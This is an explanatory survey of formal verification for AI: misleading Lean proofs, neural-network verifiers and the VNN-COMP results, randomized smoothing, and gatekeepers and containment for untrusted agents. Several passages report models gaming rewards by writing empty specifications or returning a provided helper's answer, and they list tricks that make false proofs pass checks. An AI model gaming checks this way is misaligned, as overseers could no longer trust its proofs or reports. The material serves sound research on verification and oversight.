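Lean can also wrongly report success even when its checker works perfectly. Its editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem once the checker accepts the proof. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a bug in a function that cuts pieces out of text to make these marks appear beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long.

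Most tricks for making a Lean proof misleading don't require a bug in Lean. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny wrote six misleading Lean files, five of which seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Lean reported a successful build for every file.

| Trick | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Declare 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof | Listing the axioms |
| Leave the proof unfinished with Lean's placeholder "sorry" | Listing the axioms, or noticing the build warning |
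| Turn off the proof checker with a debugging setting | Checking the stored proof again |
| Use a number system whose only number is 0 | Reading the statement |
| Change the meaning of the plus sign | Reading the definitions |
| Define "prime" so that 1 counts as prime | Reading the definition |

### When one AI system writes everything

If a person writes the specification and an AI system misunderstands the task, the proof will usually fail and reveal the misunderstanding. This protection is lost when the same system writes the specification, the program and the proof, because it can repeat the misunderstanding in all three. Suppose a shop asks for a program that removes duplicate customers from a list, and the system assumes that two customers with the same name are the same person. If it writes that assumption into both the specification and the program, the proof can be valid even though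 the program removes customers who only share a name with someone else.

Training can make this worse, because a reward for any accepted proof does not favor a demanding specification over an empty one. In Tan's experiment, the model exploited weak specifications, but it also found another shortcut. The material for one task included a helper function that already computed the answer, so the model returned that function's result. The model had not written this specification, but one that writes its own could create such shortcuts.

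*SpecRL* (2026) describes how a model could learn to write empty specifications. A meaningful specification often fails verification at first, while an empty one passes and scores higher, so the model learns to write more empty ones. The researchers gave zero reward for specifications such as "the result satisfies true" and for any use of "assume". This removes the crudest cases, but a postcondition such as "the result is at least zero" could still pass because it is not literally empty. Ma and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the specification in advance, so someone other than the model has to write it.

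A model might also learn to exploit the checker. Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof will deceive experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend some time examining and discussing it, and the flaw must go undiscovered for at least 48 hours.

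Max expects this because reinforcement learning often produces models that cheat. Thomas, who works on Lean's internals, also expects models to cheat and to find more bugs. But he thinks experts will catch them in time, because a trick that gets past the checker tends to look strange when someone inspects the proof in another way. The Collatz file supports his view, because Lean rejects its faulty definition if you write it out as ordinary code. Thomas admits that he has thought less about misleading theorem statements, which is a large gap in his case because Sonny's examples show that such statements can pass every automatic check.

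### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is for a person to read the specification. This works best when the specification is short and can be compared with an existing reference, as with Microsoft's 308 lines of Lean for ML-KEM, which follow a public standard. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n. A mathematician who knows Lean would immediately see that this is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

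Some statements are too long to check this way. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand a recent AI-written theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. People can also be wrong about which theorem a file states. Of the 290 OpenAI mathematics papers that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

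Half of CLEVER's specifications were wrong even though they were short and written by humans, so reading a specification should be combined with other ways of checking it. AI review can help somewhat, but Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

Engineers can also test a specification by making faulty versions of a correct program and checking whether the specification rejects them. For sorting, one version might return an empty list and another might drop repeated values. The specification "the output is in order" accepts both, so it is too weak. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) automates this test. It counts a postcondition as good only if it holds for the original program on its tests and rejects every faulty version. The method takes little effort and finds many weak specifications, but a specification that rejects every bug someone thought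 of may still accept others. Google DeepMind's test with two restored Signal bugs has the same limit.

Vacuous theorems are easier to rule out. An engineer only has to find one input that meets the precondition and, if the specification might be contradictory, one program that satisfies the specification.

A more demanding method is to write two specifications separately and prove them equivalent. A mistake in one usually prevents the proof. In the CLEVER audit, this comparison exposed most of the flawed reference specifications, including many that proofs about programs had missed. But good specifications can also fail this test. Claude wrote specifications that it judged valid for 78 of the 80 entries with sound references, and Sosso and colleagues inspected those judgements. It proved only 65 equivalent to the reference. Often the description allowed more than one reading, for example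 about how to handle unusual inputs.

A proof that two specifications are equivalent can also be vacuous. Specifications are equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both, so the proof succeeds even when no program can satisfy either one. This happened twice in the audit. Two authors, or two AI models, can also make the same mistake.

One command lists the axioms a Lean proof depends on, which reliably catches unfinished proofs and added assumptions. An ordinary proof should depend on at most three standard axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stronger checks for proofs that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-written proofs. One such check uses a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly that theorem, so an AI system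 cannot change the statement unnoticed.

Using several independent checkers protects against a bug in any one of them. De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean comes with four additional checkers, and one command runs them all. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Lean's official checker checked the proof, so the two checkers are not fully independent. A version in Rust guards against faults in Lean's own compiler and runtime. A false proof would now have to get past several very different programs, which is much harder than getting past two. However, de Moura says the present tools cannot handle the largest proof libraries that people are planning.

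Adding more proof checkers does not help when the statement being proved is misleading. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, December 2026) presented a statement that looked like Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. All six checks accepted the proof. The statement used Lean's subtraction for natural numbers, which stops at zero, so (3 + 3) − 20 counts as 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. Trying the number 20 exposes the trick, because 3 + 3 is not 20.

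## Proving properties of neural networks

A neural network is also a short program that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this for several layers. Its behaviour comes from the weights, so a proof has to start from them rather than from the structure of the code.

### The standard question

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) observed that most research in this field has concerned one property, local robustness, and mostly for images. A network is locally robust at a correctly labeled image x if it gives the same label to every input within distance ε of x.

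Distance here usually means the largest change to any single input number. The network gives each class a score and answers with the highest, so if the right class is c, the specification is:

f_c(x′) − f_k(x′) > 0 for every other class k and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

Researchers care about proving properties of neural networks because tiny changes to an input, often invisible to people, can make an accurate network give a wrong answer, and there are far too many possible changes to test. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has more than 10^1465 variants if each of its 3,072 numbers can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down.

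Local robustness is a precise specification, and its great advantage is that nobody has to define what a cat looks like. But it is weak, because a network that labels every picture "cat" is robust at any distance. It also covers only the surroundings of the pictures someone chose to check, and it assumes that nothing within distance ε of them should have a different label.

### Bounding a very small network

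The difficulty comes from the activation function, which each unit applies to its sum. The most common is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without an activation function, the network would be a single linear function and easy to analyse.

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has one input and two units, computes the absolute value of x, so y is never more than 1 when x is between −1 and 1. A verifier has to prove this bound from the weights, and there are several ways to try.

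**Interval bounds.** Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the two units could both output 1 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. The intervals don't record that both units depend on the same x. The method is very fast, though, and takes only a little more computation than running the network.

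**Linear relaxation.** If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 1, this line is (z + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The bound is exact because both lines are still formulas in x, so the x terms cancel. The CROWN method does this for deep networks. It starts at the output and replaces each unit with straight lines, layer by layer, until it has a bound a·x′ + b that depends only on the input. The largest value of that formula near x is a·x + b + ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …), which a computer can calculate immediately.

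The lower bound ReLU(z) ≥ αz holds for any slope α from 0 to 1. With slopes of 1 and 0 for the two units, the result is only y ≥ x, which allows y to be −1. With equal slopes, the x terms cancel, giving the exact bound y ≥ 0. An improved version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically.

Splitting treats x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 as separate cases. If x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x ≤ 1. If x ≤ 0, then y = −x ≤ 1. Each case is linear, so the analysis loses no precision.

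Splitting often proves a tighter bound than linear relaxation, though not in the previous example. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses the example y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), a network that always returns its input. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds the input. Even with the best choice of lines, linear relaxation shows only that y − x is at most 0.5, whereas splitting on the sign of x shows that y − x is 0.

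The leading tools combine the two methods in a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier first computes bounds by linear relaxation. A unit is decided if these bounds show that its input cannot change sign. If the bounds do not settle the question, the verifier picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into a positive and a negative case, and computes tighter bounds for each. A case is finished when its bounds prove the property or its assumptions contradict each other. If the verifier finds an input that breaks the property, it can stop.

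### Why the exact problem is hard

It is also possible to hand the whole question to a general solver, without any approximation. For a unit with input z between l and u, output f and a switch d that must be 0 or 1, the constraints are:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ z, f ≤ u·d, f ≤ z − l(1 − d).

When d = 1, these constraints force f = z, and when d = 0, they force f = 0, as ReLU does. The rest of the network is already linear. The engineer then adds the constraint that some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. As with proofs about programs, any values that satisfy all the constraints are a counterexample. If there are none, the network is robust around x.

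Each undecided unit can be either active or inactive, so n undecided units can mean up to 2^n cases. Katz and colleagues studied 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLU units. That allows 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90, but most of them never occur. For example, the absolute-value network has two units and so four combinations, but x and −x cannot both be positive or both be negative, which leaves two. Reluplex took advantage of this by considering a unit's two cases separately only when it had to. It proved several properties of the aircraft networks, including that they always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

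Katz and colleagues showed that proving properties of neural networks is an NP-complete problem. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known method can always find one, or rule one out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Such a method would also efficiently solve thousands of other problems for which no efficient method is known.

The link to those problems is fairly direct. A logic puzzle can be built from clauses such as "a or b or not c", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Only a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1 breaks this clause. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 for that combination and 0 for all others. If every clause has a unit like this, the outputs add up to zero exactly when the puzzle is solved. A few more units reject inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

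NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks are often much easier.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

The best evidence on proving properties of neural networks comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, on networks ranging from about 100 weights to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182.

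The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks. Time limits marked as averages are the benchmark's total time divided by the number of problems.

| Task of the network | Weights | Time limit per problem | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Classify small pictures with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 | 0 |
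| Predict settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 10 minutes (average) | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Classify pictures into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Classify large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes (average) | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The winner had no trouble with the largest network, but 77 problems on one of the smallest remained unsolved. Difficulty depends less on a network's size than on how many of its units the permitted change leaves undecided, meaning they could fall on either side of zero. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so most units stay firmly on one side. Allowing every pixel to change usually leaves many more undecided.

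The traffic-sign result also shows that a verifier often disproves the property it is checking. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them. A better verifier could not have proved those 36, because the networks were not robust.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One group of networks in the competition classifies 32-by-32-pixel pictures from a standard test set, on which ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy. For changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255, the better of two networks trained for verification classified 83.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, and for 66.0% of pictures it was provably correct on every permitted variant. For changes of up to 8 steps, the same design's figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN could not settle 5% of 60,000 problems,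 even with 1,000 seconds for each.

#### Errors in the verifiers

A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one. Eight of the 13 tools still gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT did so 94 times and α,β-CROWN once.

These counts probably miss some errors, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and catch a false "proved" only if another tool produces a counterexample. On the vision-transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with the winner's 123. It received no penalty, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof there was very unlikely to be caught. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, which is a reason to wait for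 confirmation of these proofs.

A verdict from one of these tools is therefore weaker evidence than a proof that Lean has accepted, because we have to trust the entire verifier. The developers of the runner-up, Vibecheck, produced it with Claude Code in two months. It settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error, but nobody has proved its code correct. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

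Rounding creates another gap between the proof and the running network, because most verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while the processor rounds after nearly every operation. When two scores are almost equal, rounding can change which class the network outputs. The organisers give credit for a counterexample that misses the target by up to 0.0001, but do not use such a counterexample to overrule another tool's proof.

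### Transformers and language models

Language models use the transformer design, which is harder to bound than a plain ReLU network. In each layer, "attention heads" compute a weight for each earlier token (a word or piece of a word) by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input, then rescaling the results so that the weights add up to 1. Straight-line bounds on the product of two such quantities are loose.

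The rescaling makes the weights sum to 1, which can help a verifier that takes it into account. Suppose bounds place the weights of three tokens at 0.40–0.60, 0.20–0.45 and 0.25–0.40. Taken separately, these bounds allow the second token to outweigh the first, with 0.45 against 0.40. But the third token weighs at least 0.25, so the total would then be at least 1.10. When the total is 1, the first token's weight exceeds the second's by at least 0.05.

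In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this fact, and a representation that keeps the products exact in some layers, to analyse GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. They let every number that encodes the prompt change by up to 0.002 and ask whether the model's most likely next token stays the same. For 45 of 50 prompts, the method proved that no other token among the 20 leading candidates could replace it. For 20 of those prompts, it proved this for the full vocabulary.

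The end-to-end results are not strict proofs, because part of the error bound is an estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor of 2. A search for counterexamples found none. The certified region around a prompt also contains no other prompt that a user could type, because a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, by the researchers' calibration.

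Strict verification does not yet scale to the whole of GPT-2, even though it is an old model, according to Ladner and Althoff (2026). In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, they analyse it one layer at a time and propose to join the layers by proving that every output of one layer falls within the region already verified for the next. At the one layer for which they report the shortfall, the verified regions are about five times too small for this proof.

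Current models are far larger. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's technical report. That is about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2, and over 10 million times as many as the vision transformers on which α,β-CROWN left 77 problems unsolved. Memory is one practical barrier. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that standard tools need the weights and the coefficients of the bounds to fit on a single processor, and adapts methods for spreading the work over several. This allows larger networks, but the bounds still get looser with every layer.

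### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a statistical method that avoids bounding the network's internals. It analyzes a new classifier built from the network rather than the network itself. This classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer.

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the network returns the top class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the smoothed answer cannot change within the radius

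R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. Distance here is ordinary straight-line distance, not the largest single change. If all that is known about the other classes is that p_B ≤ 1 − p_A, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

This holds because a small shift in the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. In the worst case, the copies assigned to the top class all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the input moves straight towards it. The top class then keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original input.

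Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and allowed a 0.1% chance that the resulting guarantee was wrong. This works for a network of any design, as long as the developer has enough computing power to run it that many times. But even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, so a larger radius requires more noise.

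More noise makes the classifier less accurate. With σ = 0.25, the network for large photographs classified 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same design. It was certifiably correct within a radius of 0.5 on 49% of pictures. With σ = 0.5, accuracy fell to 57%, and the network was certifiably correct within a radius of 1 on 37%. These radii are small. On a photograph of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each number by about a third of one brightness step.

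Sampling can also put an upper bound on how often a language model misbehaves. If none of n independent samples is harmful, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion replies would therefore take about three billion samples. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to get rigorous bounds on such rare events, and notes that earlier techniques produced estimates with no guarantee of accuracy. These bounds hold for inputs drawn at random in a specified way, so they give little assurance against an attacker, who chooses inputs because they are unusual.

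### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

Interval and linear bounds treat the weights as arbitrary numbers. If researchers could discover how a network actually works, they might be able to write a much shorter proof. This is the idea behind Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network has learned.)

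Researchers trained 151 very small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Inspecting the weights revealed a simple method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, then copies the number it attends to most.

The aim was to prove a lower limit on a network's accuracy over all inputs, not just its robustness near a few of them. Running the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences gives its exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters, and checks only worst-case sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It takes about 34 million operations and guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. An even shorter proof, which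 relies more heavily on the explanation of how the network works, takes about 2 million operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

The guarantee shrinks because the explanation is incomplete. The weights also contain what looks like noise, and a proof has to assume that this noise does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues, who studied one-layer networks, regard the buildup of these errors as the main obstacle. If each layer could triple an unexplained error, the worst-case bound on an error of 0.001 would exceed 500 after 12 layers, even if the real errors mostly cancelled out.

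*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-ups, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and presents the method mainly as a way to test explanations, since a better explanation yields a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. Zhang and colleagues recently applied it this way to the language model GPT-2, studying two first-layer attention heads that earlier researchers had found attend to an earlier copy of the same word. They examined both heads on 60 sentences, allowing changes of up to 0.0005. They proved that one head kept its main target in all 60 sentences, but could certify the other in only one sentence.

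Ladner and Althoff studied a more popular kind of explanation, in which researchers train a second network to imitate part of a language model using "features" that people can label, such as "pathogens". Researchers do this because single units in the model respond to many unrelated things. Replacing one word with a synonym often changed which features were most active. Retraining the imitation for verification cut the proven limit on its error by about 90%. But for only two or three of the 20 strongest features could the verifier guarantee that they would stay among the strongest. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2, the model being imitated, so even a perfect imitation would have it.

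These are the first formal guarantees of their kind for language models, but they cover only the accuracy of an explanation, not how the model behaves.

### What unlimited computing power would leave unsolved

General-purpose AI models are hard to verify because it is difficult both to compute a proof and to state the property to be proved. Unlimited computing power would remove only the first difficulty. GPT-2, for example, reads at most 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so it has about 10^4814 possible inputs. Because this number is finite, an unlimited computer could run the model on every input and settle any property that a program can test by looking at inputs and outputs, such as whether some prompt makes the model print a particular password.

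Gross and colleagues say that their method can handle any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. Nobody has a formal specification for deception, so "the model does not deceive people" cannot yet be proved this way. Suppose a car dealer's AI assistant tells a customer, "Our inspection found no damage." The same sentence could be honest, mistaken or deliberately misleading, depending on what the inspection covered, what information the assistant had, and what the customer will conclude.

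One way around this is to have a second AI model judge the replies, and to prove that it never flags one. This property is precise, and a computer with unlimited power could check it, but it only describes the judge's output. A reply that deceives the customer would still satisfy it if the judge failed to flag the reply, and a search over every possible input would include all the replies that the judge gets wrong.

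Another approach is to define deception by what happens inside the model, for example by requiring that it never assert something it represents as false. This is closer to what people mean by deception, but it requires a reliable way to tell what a network represents, and the unstable features in GPT-2 suggest that researchers do not have one. More computing power would make the bounds on those features exact but would not establish which pattern of activity amounts to believing something.

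Developers can instead choose narrower properties that are easy to state, such as a rule that an AI agent never transfers more than $1,000. Enforcing such a rule usually does not require proving anything about the network, because an ordinary program can check each transfer before it goes through. Engineers can verify that program with the methods they use for other software.

Even robustness is hard to define for language, because changing one word can change the correct answer, as with "take the pills with food" and "take the pills without food." Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next word for 21% of sentences. These changes may be harmless, since many sentences can continue in several good ways.

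The sentence-classification benchmark in the competition shows how much a formal specification can leave out. Its networks detect, for example, when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. The designers generated paraphrases of each question, used a separate language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing those lists. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, but the box may not contain every way of asking the question. A counterexample may also be a list of numbers that matches no sentence.

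Even unlimited computing power would not supply the missing specification. It would help improve definitions, because a computer could search for cases in which a proposed definition of deception gives a strange result. People would have to judge those cases, and might disagree.

For other networks, computing the proof is the main obstacle. Engineers can specify quite precisely what a collision-avoidance system or a power-grid controller must never do. Some already use certificates to check small neural controllers against equations for the physical system.

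## Proving that an AI system's actions are safe in the world

A proof that a power-grid controller will not cause a blackout has to cover the grid as well as the controller. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a general design for such proofs, which they call guaranteed safe AI. The design needs a world model of the system's surroundings and a specification of which effects on them are acceptable. A verifier then has to produce a guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof that harm never happens or an upper limit on its probability. Ideally, they write, society would set that limit collectively.

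Proponents of formal verification argue that testing alone cannot guarantee that an AI system's actions are safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Relying on tests also means assuming that future conditions will resemble the test conditions. That is a poor assumption if an AI system can recognise a test, or if powerful AI itself changes the conditions.

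### A certificate for a cold store

Imagine a controller for a refrigerated store full of medicines. Let x be how many degrees too warm the store is, with negative numbers meaning too cold. Each minute the controller removes half of the error, while deliveries, open doors and the weather add or remove some heat:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w

Engineers believe the disturbance w always lies between −1 and 1. The error is at most 2 degrees in either direction when the controller starts, and the medicines spoil if it ever exceeds 3 degrees.

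The equation and the limit on w are the world model, and the specification is that |x| never exceeds 3. Simulations can't try every sequence of disturbances, but a short proof covers them all. If |x| is at most 2, then a minute later it is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so the error never leaves the range from −2 to 2.

That range is a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check and that, if valid, proves that a property holds. It does the same job as the loop invariant in binary search. Control engineers call it a barrier certificate and usually write it as a function, here B(x) = |x| − 2. Checking it means confirming that B is zero or less at every permitted start, that B is positive in every unsafe state, and that no permitted disturbance can raise B from zero or less to above zero.

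A barrier certificate shows that a system never enters an unsafe state. To show that it converges to a target state, engineers use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls over time. Without disturbances, the temperature error |x| is a Lyapunov function for the store because it halves every minute. With disturbances, it still falls whenever it is above 2. If the store starts 10 degrees too warm, the error is at most 6 degrees after one minute, then 4, 3 and 2.5 after each following minute, and this upper bound continues to approach 2.

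Some disturbances have no firm limit and can only be described by probabilities. Engineers can then look for a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value never rises. One example is the money of a gambler who plays fair games and never borrows. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, however they bet. Similarly, suppose engineers find a risk score that is a supermartingale, is never negative, starts at 1 and is at least 100 in every unsafe state. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1%. Ammann's list of theory projects for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme includes one on certificates of this kind.

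A real power grid has too many variables to guess a certificate by hand. Ammann therefore favours neural certificates, in which engineers train a network to act as the function B. A checker then searches for states that break one of the conditions, and the engineers use any it finds in the next round of training. Suppose the engineers want to allow for disturbances of up to 1.4 in the cold store. If the first candidate is the range up to 2.5, the checker finds that an error of 2.5 can grow to 1.25 + 1.4 = 2.65, which is outside the range. The range up to 2.8 passes, because 1.4 + 1.4 = 2.8. Checking a neural certificate means bounding a network's output over a whole region, so this approach is subject to the limits of the neural-network verifiers.

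### When the world model is wrong

Now suppose a heatwave produces disturbances of up to 1.6. Starting from 2, the error can grow to 2.6, then 2.9, then 3.05, and the medicines spoil. The proof is still valid, because it covers only disturbances of up to 1. No checker could have found the mistake, because it was in the engineers' assumption about the weather.

Designers can make such a failure less likely by finding the largest disturbance that the design can tolerate, which here is 1.5. The range up to 3 is then a valid certificate, because 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 = 3. They can also add a monitor that detects violations of the model by calculating each disturbance from two successive temperatures. When the error rises from 2 to 2.6, the disturbance must have been 1.6, so the alarm sounds while the medicines are still safe.

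Ammann describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with one certificate for all three. Suppose the store has a powerful backup cooler that removes 80% of the error each minute but is too expensive to run all the time. Until the first disturbance above 1, the error is at most 2. If no disturbance exceeds 2, the first one above 1 can raise the error to at most 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 3. The monitor then starts the backup, which brings the error down to at most 0.2 × 3 + 2 = 2.6 and keeps it below 3 for as long as it runs. The combined system tolerates disturbances of up to 2, compared with 1.5 for the main controller alone, but the proof now also assumes that the thermometer is accurate and that the backup starts when the monitor triggers it.

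Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest including the chance of a faulty model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one-minute steps and a one-in-a-million chance of error at each, the guarantee for a year is only 59%. A 99% guarantee would require a chance of error below about one in 52 million per step.

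This bound is often pessimistic. A single disturbance of 1.6 raises the store's error to at most 2.6, and the error then shrinks again. But large disturbances often occur together, as when a door jams open on a hot day, and an attacker could hold the door open on purpose. It is also unclear where anyone would get a trustworthy ε for a situation that has never occurred.

### Grades of assurance

Few systems are as simple as the cold store, so Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

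| Grade | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against some human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | A standard set of tests |
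| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved to be faithful simplifications of fundamental physics | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some concepts | Fuzzing that sees only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Rules assembled from parts that AI wrote and people audited | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal state |
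| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same search, guided by the system's internal state |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on how much remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

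Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier of grade 8 or higher. But a high verifier grade doesn't make up for a poor world model. The cold-store proof gets a 10 for its verifier because anyone can read the proof, but its world model is grade 3 at best and was wrong about heatwaves.

One system can combine models of different grades. Engineers might have an excellent model of a robot's sensors and a much rougher one of the people around it. People are especially hard to model because a model that predicted them accurately would itself be an AI system with general human abilities, and would probably be impossible to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing everything a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. The cold store already works this way, since its model assumes a limit on how much heat can get in rather than predicting when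 anyone will open the door.

### Gatekeepers

With a world model, a specification and a checker, people can use an AI system that they don't trust. The AI proposes an action, or a controller that will choose many actions, along with a certificate. A separate program called a gatekeeper checks the certificate and allows the proposal only if the certificate is valid. Otherwise, the existing controller keeps running.

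Suppose an AI system tries to cut the cold store's electricity bill by removing less of the error each minute. It first proposes removing 30% and offers the range up to 2 as a certificate. The gatekeeper calculates that an error of 2 can become 0.7 × 2 + 1 = 2.4, which is outside the range, and rejects the proposal. No other certificate would have worked, because the error can grow from 2 to 2.4, 2.68, 2.88 and 3.01. The AI then proposes removing 40% and offers the range up to 2.5. An error of 2.5 can become at most 0.6 × 2.5 + 1 = 2.5, which is still within the range, so the gatekeeper accepts the cheaper controller. The check works the same way whether the AI is honest, careless or trying to spoil the medicines.

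Researchers have begun to apply this idea to AI agents that use software tools. *Containment Verification* (2026) uses the verifier Dafny to prove properties of the boundary between an agent and the outside world. The proof holds whichever action the agent chooses, so it does not require trust in the AI model, its training or its instructions. Users must still trust the policy enforced at the boundary, Dafny and a small piece of connecting code. The proof also assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through that boundary, so it does not cover an agent that finds another way out.

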